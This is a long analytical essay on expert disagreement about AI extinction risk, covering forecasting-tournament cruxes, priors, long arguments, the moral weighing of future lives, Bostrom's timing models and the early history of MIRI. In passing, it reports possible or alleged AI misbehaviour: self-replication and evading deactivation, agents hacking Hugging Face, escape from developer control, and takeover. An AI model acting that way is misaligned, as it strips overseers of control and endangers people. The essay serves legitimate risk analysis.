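Rosenberg and colleagues organised their results around four possible explanations of the disagreement: the two sides don't understand each other, they expect different things by 2030, they expect different things in the long run, or they disagree about matters more basic than AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they misunderstood each other. At the end of the project, they asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side had written. The concerned participants knew sceptics think that killing everyone is hard, that extinction would need many things to go wrong, and that the case for danger rests on theory. The sceptics knew that concerned people consider alignment an unsolved technical problem and expect competition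 to make companies careless.

However, a commenter on the institute's announcement of the report noticed that the sceptics' summary omits the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right, several of them unlikely. The omission is important because this is where the two groups' ways of reasoning differ most. The sceptics could repeat the individual claims about alignment and incentives without having seen how the concerned group put them together.

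### What could change minds by 2030

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. Participants and staff proposed about 250 that would be resolved by 2030, and the institute collected forecasts on the best 33. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened. A good crux concerns an event that has a fair chance of happening and would change people's estimates of the risk a lot. An alarming event that almost certainly won't happen makes a poor crux, because they expect to learn little by waiting for it.

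The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". One participant, a sceptic under the alias Blake, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while a participant under the alias Yael put it at 22.9%.

- If METR finds these abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%. The gap *widens* to about 30 points.
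- If METR doesn't find them, Yael comes down to 19.4% and Blake hardly moves. The gap narrows to about 19 points.

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combine into 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability gives an average future gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today's. On the logarithmic measure the team prefers, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. Most of this reduction comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and the worried person becomes slightly less worried.

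Some much-discussed questions were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate if they learned that the American economy had grown by at least 4% a year to 2030, or that the government had required testing of AI systems.

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, by 2030, put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimate had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is simple conformity. A person who trusts certain people's reasoning can take a change in their views as a sign that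 good evidence has turned up. But it does mean that each side relies on different people to detect danger and doesn't trust the people the other side relies on.

All these conditional forecasts are shaky. When participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median estimate was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. People may also misjudge what will change their estimates. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of policy.

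### Near agreement over a thousand years

The groups' long-term forecasts are much more alike. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The groups' median forecasts for when AI would first cause one of these were as follows.

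| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole millennium, then, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of disaster and the sceptics a 30% chance. (The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The first row suggests that the two sides differ about more than timing. The concerned group's final estimate for this century was more than 150 times the sceptics' on the narrow definition of catastrophe, but less than five times theirs on the wider one. So a large part of the apparent disagreement is about whether an AI disaster would be total, and most of the rest disappears over the longer horizon. A sceptic who thinks that AI may well ruin many lives, but that some people in remote places would survive almost anything,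 will give a tiny probability on the narrow definition and a substantial one on the wider definition.

Timing still matters. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Both groups expect highly capable AI this century, so the sceptics must expect something to hold it back for a long time afterwards. Their reasons included a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and societies choosing not to deploy the AI they have built. They also gave more weight to AI remaining a tool, a view that Field's survey linked with lower concern.

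The sceptics gave low estimates but still took the risk seriously. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity is 1% or 25%, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Two people can therefore give very different risk estimates and still agree on what to do.

### Slow change or a smarter species

The remaining differences had little to do with AI itself. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take decades to spread, old ones persist, people react to dangers, and forecasts of sudden upheaval mostly fail. They therefore saw human extinction within eighty years as an extraordinary claim that needs more than a clever argument to support it.

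The concerned participants started from a different historical example: many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on a new continent. To these participants, if companies are about to create something that surpasses us in intelligence as we surpassed those animals, the extraordinary claim is that we would carry on as before. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that both groups accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but apply this principle to opposite claims.

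Both starting points are generalizations from real events, so the dispute is over which events AI resembles. Philosophers and forecasters call this the choice of a reference class. The facts about AI don't settle the choice, because it depends on which features of AI a person considers important, such as that people manufacture it or that it may out-think them. This is as clear a case of a worldview commitment affecting a risk estimate as the literature offers, although the study can't show where the commitment came from. Rosenberg and colleagues list training, personality and social incentives as possible sources.

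The same choice divides Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor from their opponents. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out a position that many sceptics of imminent superintelligence now share. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a habit common to utopian and dystopian writers. Anyone who agrees with them has no reason to consider the fate of the large mammals when estimating the risk from AI.

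### What a prior does to evidence

Suppose an experiment produces a result that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is if AI isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each person converts their earlier probability of catastrophe into odds, multiplies by ten, and converts the new odds back into a probability.

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999, which rise tenfold after the experiment to 10 to 999, or about 1%. A concerned person who starts at 25% has odds of 1 to 3, which rise to 10 to 3, or about 77%. The two agree about what the experiment showed and both reason correctly, but the gap between their probabilities of catastrophe grows from 25 percentage points to 76.

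The sceptic would need evidence about 250 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't to reach 20%, where the concerned group ended. Two independent results, each ten times likelier if the danger is real, would raise the sceptic's probability only to 9%, and a third would raise it to 50%. The concerned person would need evidence 333 times likelier if the danger isn't real to come down to 0.1%. Very little that happens in one year provides evidence that strong, so a persistent gap doesn't show that either side is ignoring the evidence.

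A low prior also limits how much a person can expect to change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later moving above 1%. If the sceptic thought that chance was 20%, the average of their possible future estimates would exceed 0.2%, and they ought to raise their present estimate. This limit is part of the reason that no crux did much to close the gap.

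People often disagree about how strong the evidence is and which way it points, though the example assumes that they agree. The project asked what participants would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said that the risk of catastrophe would be higher, eight said lower and four said the same. Some reasoned that AI able to produce such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought that people must have learned to control it, or they would not be getting so much useful work out of it. Optimists and pessimists were each split on this question, so the disagreement isn't just a result of each group interpreting the evidence to fit its existing view.

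### Long arguments

The sceptics' most frequent complaint was that the case for extinction has too many steps. An argument might have six premises that must all hold, such as that people build very capable AI, that it pursues goals of its own, and that those goals conflict with ours. Someone who finds each premise 80% likely, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion a probability of 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%, while someone who finds each premise 50% likely should give it about 1.6%. Neither person considers any step implausible, but a 30-point difference at each step, which might not even come up in conversation, produces a more than sixteenfold difference in the probability of the conclusion.

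Teshi, the alias of a member of the concerned group, wrote that sceptics reason from "default-success". They list the events that extinction requires, multiply their probabilities, and get a low chance of extinction. Concerned people reason from "default-failure", applying the same method to survival and getting a low chance of that instead. With six requirements at 80% each, the sceptics' approach gives a 26% chance of catastrophe and the concerned group's gives 74%. The arithmetic is the same, but the answers differ because each person has decided beforehand which outcome needs explaining. That decision mostly reflects whether they expect slow change or displacement by a smarter species.

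Either method can mislead. People who multiply tend to treat the steps as independent when a single fact, such as AI being far more capable than expected, could make several of them true together. They may also count one route to disaster and forget the others. The number of steps is partly a matter of style, and a determined writer can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into ten conditions. But a vivid story of how the world ends makes it hard to notice where events might have gone differently, especially for its author.

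Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, described a similar division within AI safety in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts from 2022. The engineering approach, as he calls it, starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or are likely to become so. The philosophy approach starts from the limiting case of a very advanced system and allows thought experiments about machines that nobody can yet build. Steinhardt came from the engineering side but concluded that his colleagues underrate philosophy. He argued from experience that because machine-learning systems have repeatedly gained qualitatively new abilities as they grew larger, future systems will differ in kind from present ones, and researchers need some way of thinking about systems they can't yet test.

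That argument weakens the claim that evidence favours gradualism and only theory favours alarm. However, it gives little support to any particular thought experiment, because knowing that the next system will surprise us is compatible with nearly every view of how it will do so.

A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed that the concerned group's taste for long arguments may be a side effect of their position, not a trait of the group. Nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that killed everyone, so a sceptic can just point to that record. Anyone who claims that the future will break with the record has to explain why, and the explanation will have several steps whatever the speaker's temperament. Someone who replied accepted this but said that it doesn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong no matter why people make them. They added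 that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that counts heavily against it.

Another commenter pointed out that it would help settle the question to know whether concerned people trust multi-step arguments on every subject or only about AI. If they do so on every subject, the trait belongs to their general outlook, but if only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to extinction from nuclear weapons and disease as well as from AI, though the difference was much larger for AI. That fits a general difference in outlook, but it also fits selection, since people who study a catastrophe for a living have often chosen to do so because they fear it.

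### Track records

If one side's worldview is better, its short-range forecasts should be better too. In 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the predictions with those answers.

Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025. Across that result and the results on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

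The experts gave each of these four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress if the results were independent. They aren't, because all four resulted from the rapid improvement of language models. Together they favor the experts' view by a factor between two and 65, probably closer to two.

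Faster AI progress is evidence about speed and only indirectly about danger. The sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI by 2100. Faster progress undermines their argument that 2100 is too soon for dangerous AI, but it does not address their doubts about whether AI would want to kill everyone or be able to.

The two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved questions overall. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for example, and the experts more so. Most important for this dispute, the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of any long-range risk. Comparing track records cannot settle the dispute until at least 2030, when the next large set of questions falls due.

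Recent developments already bear on some of the 2023 cruxes, including whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. AI has since solved problems that had been open for decades, so the answer is very probably yes. By the participants' own account, this should hardly change their forecasts. The median sceptic expected to move to a 0.12% probability of catastrophe, and the median concerned participant to 20%.

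Another crux is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it shows "power-seeking behavior", which includes autonomous hacking. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but LeCun and Bengio disagree about whether they did so autonomously, and the crux also depends on what OpenAI then did with the system. Rosenberg and colleagues had foreseen that people would interpret such questions differently. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine an alarming version of the event, while someone who thinks it is safe will imagine one that meets the criteria on a technicality.

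The concerned group's favourite crux, which tracks the opinions of five alignment researchers, looks unlikely to reassure them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that one of the five, Paul Christiano, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. It therefore seems unlikely that his fears have halved, although he is only one of the five and this isn't a probability for 2100.

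### Forecasts after the acceleration of 2026

The clearest changes of mind in 2026 came from people who were already worried. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, regularly publishes revisions to its forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

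Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a big revision to their forecasts on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters calculate from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

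Lifland and colleagues did revise their forecast in response to evidence, which critics of the AI safety community sometimes say doesn't happen. But they changed only a date. METR's estimate didn't test or change their long-held belief that automated AI research would be extremely dangerous if it came before researchers knew how to align it. Mowshowitz, who shares their fears, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below even. He complains that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were describing the same acceleration. Apparently many forecasters discounted the companies' statements but believed METR, so their trust in the source affected when they changed their forecasts.

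On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the normal-technology view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology", expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. They keep the 2025 essay's central claim that people and organisations change slowly and will therefore set the pace of AI's effects. For example, they argue that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make drug testing faster without making it unsafe.

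Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take such bottlenecks seriously, and place themselves in the corner where people do both. Many heads of AI companies share a different corner with some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both groups assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

Kapoor and colleagues also draw on different evidence from the AI Futures Project. In their own tests, AI agents tried to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and tasks where it can't. This is compatible with METR's estimate, since a laboratory full of people using AI can double its pace even if no agent can yet write a good paper alone. The two groups disagree about how to extend the trend. Lifland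 and colleagues extrapolate recent gains until AI can replace the researchers, whereas Kapoor and colleagues doubt that gains on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks.

The two groups' research agendas follow from their assumptions. The AI Futures Project calls for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues are founding an organisation to measure AI's ability to do open-ended research, study how institutions adopt AI, and make society more resilient to its misuse. They say their worldview and priors inform which questions they ask and how they answer them.

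The next year or two should show who is right about automated research, but may show less about the risk of catastrophe. Slow institutions are a good reason to doubt that AI will cure most diseases by 2030, because a cure needs trials, regulators and doctors. They are a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could do great harm, since a system that had escaped its developers' control would not need anyone to adopt it. Sceptics would answer that such a system would still have to act in the physical world, where people would try to stop it, and forecasts of research speed don't help predict whether those people would succeed.

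## How moral commitments change which harms come first

Two researchers can both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and still disagree about whether to work on preventing it. They may differ about how bad each kind of mistake would be, whose lives count, or whether it is right to add up harms to different people.

### How sure is sure enough

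Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. The classic argument about it is in Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison needs more evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

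Decision theory turns the idea into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm (acting when there is no danger) and *M* the cost of a miss (failing to act when there is one). If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

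A researcher who considers a missed harm 99 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. One who considers the two equally bad should act only when it exceeds 50%. If they agree that the probability is 5%, only the first should act.

The rule can also start from a probability and give how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify acting. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic's final estimate was 0.12%, which still justifies acting if a miss is more than about 830 times as bad as a false alarm. For the median concerned participant, at 20%, a miss need only be more than four times as bad. If a false alarm means a few years of slower progress and a miss means that everyone dies, a ratio of 830 is not outlandish, which helps explain why a sceptic could call even a 1% risk far too high.

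Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue that setting such a threshold properly requires knowing the base rate, which is how common the danger is to begin with. Two laboratories with the same test and the same values could therefore reasonably respond differently to an alarm if one has grounds to think that dangerous models are rarer.

Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that values also affect research before anyone announces a result. Her example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. Somebody has to choose the balance, and in toxicology that choice affects public health. People who test AI models for deception face a similar choice when they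 decide how much suspicious behaviour counts as a finding.

Douglas thinks that how terrible extinction would be can be a reason to demand less proof before taking precautions, but not a reason to consider extinction more probable, because values are not evidence.

Some philosophers would keep values out of science even here. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, defends two old objections to that argument. Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. Isaac Levi held that decisions about how to act require value judgments but decisions about what to believe do not. Rudner had answered the first objection in advance by arguing that to report a probability of 5% is already to accept the hypothesis that the evidence supports 5%. Henschen thinks such replies fail. Steele, in *The scientist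 qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but maintains that scientists who advise governments can't avoid value judgments. The dispute hardly matters for the choice of a research agenda, because choosing a topic is an action, and even Levi would allow values a role in it.

### Counting everyone who might live

The threshold rule assumes that acting removes the danger completely. A research project usually reduces it only slightly, if at all, so people who compare projects often multiply the reduction in risk by the number of lives at stake. The result depends greatly on whose lives they count.

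In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being, whoever enjoys it, should put reducing existential risk far ahead of settling space quickly. He calculates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, assuming it has 10¹³ stars that could each support 10¹⁰ people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay would use up only a small fraction of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years.

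*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives a more cautious version. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10²⁴, but they also do their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that no digital minds exist. Their benchmark for doing good now is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

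For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then save an expected 100 future lives on the lowest population estimate and a trillion on the highest. Asteroid detection, by contrast, does better than bednets on the two higher estimates but worse on the lowest.

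The argument relies on counting a future life as much as a present one. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that it fails if people discount the future even modestly. At 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. The argument relies less on the view that it is bad for happy people never to exist. An AI takeover or a permanent AI-backed dictatorship might leave a huge population living badly, and someone who rejects that view can still want to prevent this suffering.

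### Justice and people harmed now

A researcher who puts justice first can accept these probabilities but reject how longtermists compare the outcomes. If a biased system wrongly denies someone medical care, an identifiable organisation has wronged that person and owes them redress, whereas nobody owes redress to a person who is never born. Some philosophers therefore hold that pressing present duties, such as repairing past injustice, take precedence over promoting welfare in the far future. Many AI ethics researchers also make a separate claim, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

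Another version of the position holds that no number of tiny benefits can outweigh a grave harm to someone. A project that cuts extinction risk by one in 10 million, for example, makes each living person safer by about as much as skipping a bicycle ride of three or four miles. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would rule out duties people do have. A British citizen deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, and so can someone deciding whether to vote or cut carbon emissions, yet in at least some of these cases people have a duty to act. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This is a large concession because advocates of present justice say they face that choice.

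Prioritarianism, a milder position, adds up benefits across people but gives extra weight to benefits for those who are badly off. It can therefore be compared directly with longtermism.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A is safety research that would cut the risk of human extinction by one in 10,000. Project B would correct biased medical software and prevent harm equivalent to losing 10,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, Project A would save an expected 800,000 lives, even without counting future generations. A prioritarian could prefer Project B only by giving the people it helps more than eighty times the usual weight.

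If Project A instead cuts the risk by only one in 10 million, it is worth 800 present lives, and Project B is clearly better. But if 10¹⁶ future lives also count, a number between Greaves and MacAskill's two lower estimates, Project A is worth a billion lives.

| Cut in extinction risk from Project A | Value in present lives | Value in future lives, if there are 10¹⁶ | Better project for present people | Better project if future people count |
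|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion | A | A |
| 1 in 800,000 | 10,000 | 12.5 billion | Equal | A |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 billion | B | A |
| 1 in 10 trillion | Less than 1 | 1,000 | B | B |

Moral views about the future matter most when risk reductions are tiny. Longtermism changes the choice only when the reduction is between one in a trillion and one in 800,000.

Moral commitments also matter more for people with low risk estimates. Suppose a project would remove one thousandth of the extinction risk. For someone who puts that risk at 20%, the project would save 1.6 million present lives in expectation, far more than Project B, but for someone who puts it at 0.12%, it would save 9,600, slightly fewer than Project B. Only the second person would need longtermism, or some other reason to give extinction extra weight, to prefer the project to Project B.

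The published estimates follow the same pattern. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.008 present lives, about a third as many as bednets. If the risk is 5% instead of 0.1% and the rest stays the same, it would save 0.4, sixteen times as many as bednets. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* gives a similar result, with rough costs per present life saved of $375 for AI risk and $4,500 for bednets. It puts animal welfare work at $450 per equivalent human life, close enough to the AI figure that it finds no strong case for putting extinction first unless future people count. Concern about AI extinction therefore need not depend on longtermism, though the claim that extinction should come before everything else often does.

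### The cost of waiting

If advanced AI would save lives, that is also a moral reason not to delay it, even for people who reject the accelerationists' wider doctrine. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would prevent about a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts extinction risk by more than 0.075 percentage points.

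If 10¹⁶ future lives count too, those 6 million deaths would be worth accepting for a cut in extinction risk of less than one in a billion. Longtermists can still have reason to oppose a delay, because other dangers continue in the meantime. If war and engineered diseases carry a 0.01% risk of extinction each year, and safe superintelligence would remove it, a year's wait has to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.01 percentage points to be worthwhile. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs these two kinds of risk and finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk from AI of a few percent, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept more.

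More than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered when to build superintelligence from the standpoint of people who already exist. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would permanently give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

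The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when safety research has lowered the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting is better as long as another year of research protects more people than would die during that year and miss the benefits. If a launch today would carry a 20% risk, his formula gives an optimal wait of zero when research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, eight months when it removes 10%, and two and a half years when it removes 50%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait is about nine years, when the risk would be 19%.

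These waits are probably too short because the model overstates how many people die each year in the near term. To get an average of 40 remaining years, it assumes that 2.5% of people die every year from the start. The actual rate is under 0.8% (62 million deaths among eight billion people), because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years. There is still a case for some urgency, but the case for hurrying by months is much weaker.

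Bostrom's fuller models assume that safety research goes fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that badly run pauses could drive work underground or into the military, and says that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

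The two papers emphasise opposite things mainly because they consider the interests of different people. *Astronomical Waste* noted that someone who cares only about existing people must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. In a note introducing the later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse timing from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but that this "might never get done".

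Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of the paper expects people to cite it as general support for speed, although its calculation sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one part of a better view. Another respondent to the paper points out that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. This makes the calculation more relevant to politics than its critics allow, but that doesn't make it a good guide to what is right.

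### Objections to the sums

Many people distrust these calculations because the numbers are guesses. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy, and list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points in their case. They reply that reversing their conclusion would take guesses less reasonable than their own. With 10¹⁴ future people, AI safety would do worse than bednets if, for example, the risk of catastrophe were only 0.001% and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that. This reply addresses the view that safety research does a little good, but is less effective against the view that it may do harm, for example by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to suppose that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, but they offer no measurement.

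A related worry is that enormous numbers can justify almost anything. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but it almost certainly saves no one and lets the thousand die. Many people would call it fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill reply that any consistent rule against such gambles also has a strange consequence, because at some point it must reject a slightly smaller chance of a prize no matter how much larger the prize becomes.

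Greaves and MacAskill add that the chances in AI safety may not be small enough to raise the problem. It is sensible to wear a bicycle helmet against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and in their example, spending $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. This is a good answer for governments, but for a person who gives $10,000 of that billion, the chance falls to one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case there is less clear.

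Rights pose a different problem, because they limit what anyone may do to improve the overall outcome. Greaves and MacAskill accept that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever is at stake. They argue that giving money to safety research or choosing it as a career violates nobody's rights, so high stakes can decide those choices. That seems correct for a researcher choosing a topic, but it doesn't extend to launching superintelligence. The surgery comparison fails there because a company or government would impose the risk on everyone, whereas a patient accepts it for himself.

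Fairness complicates the case for speed as well. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch. It would favour a later one if the worst misfortune were dying before about seventy, since the young would lose the most in a failed launch. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks extra years in restored health would be well worth having. But he leaves open how countries and individuals would share the gains. If the poor bore the same risk as everyone else and received the treatments last, or never, concern for the worse off would give much less reason to hurry.

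## How the AI safety community turned beliefs about superintelligence into a research field

The AI safety community began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer who set out in 2000 to build superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he was warning that it could kill everyone. His history and that of the field that grew up around his writing provide a real case for checking the links between researchers' commitments, risk estimates and agendas.

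In a 1960 essay discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" closer. Hardly anyone tried to turn that warning into a research programme for the next forty years, so believing in the danger was evidently not enough to create a field.

### One worldview, two agendas

In the 1990s, people who took superintelligence seriously found one another on internet mailing lists. The best-known list belonged to the Extropians, a Californian group who hoped that technology would end ageing, expand human intelligence and take people into space. They were transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Yudkowsky joined their list as a teenager, and Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson also posted to it.

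Yudkowsky was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted to build a superintelligence quickly because people were dying every day and he believed it could save them. He didn't worry much about its goals, because he thought that if anything is truly right, a mind far cleverer than ours would discover it and act on it.

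In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky describes giving up this view in the early 2000s. He came to think that a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without the goals being good ones. Unless its makers worked out how to give it the right goals, he thought, it would probably destroy humanity in pursuit of the wrong ones. His institute therefore turned from building superintelligence to studying how to make it safe.

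He kept most of his worldview. He still thought that superintelligence was possible, that it would decide humanity's future and that a few people could affect how it turned out. He dropped one belief, that great intelligence brings goodness, and his agenda reversed. No employer pushed him to change, since he had founded the institute himself for the opposite purpose, and his early writings confirm that he once held the view he later rejected. This is good evidence that a belief can drive an agenda, at least in one person. It also suggests that a general outlook such as transhumanism does little by itself to determine an agenda, and accelerationists still draw on it to argue for faster AI development.

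Yudkowsky then spent several years teaching others to reason as he did. From 2006 he wrote hundreds of essays on probability, cognitive bias and AI for a blog he shared with Hanson, and in 2009 the essays became the core of a new discussion site, LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many of today's leading safety researchers credit his warnings and his Harry Potter fan fiction with helping persuade them to join the field.

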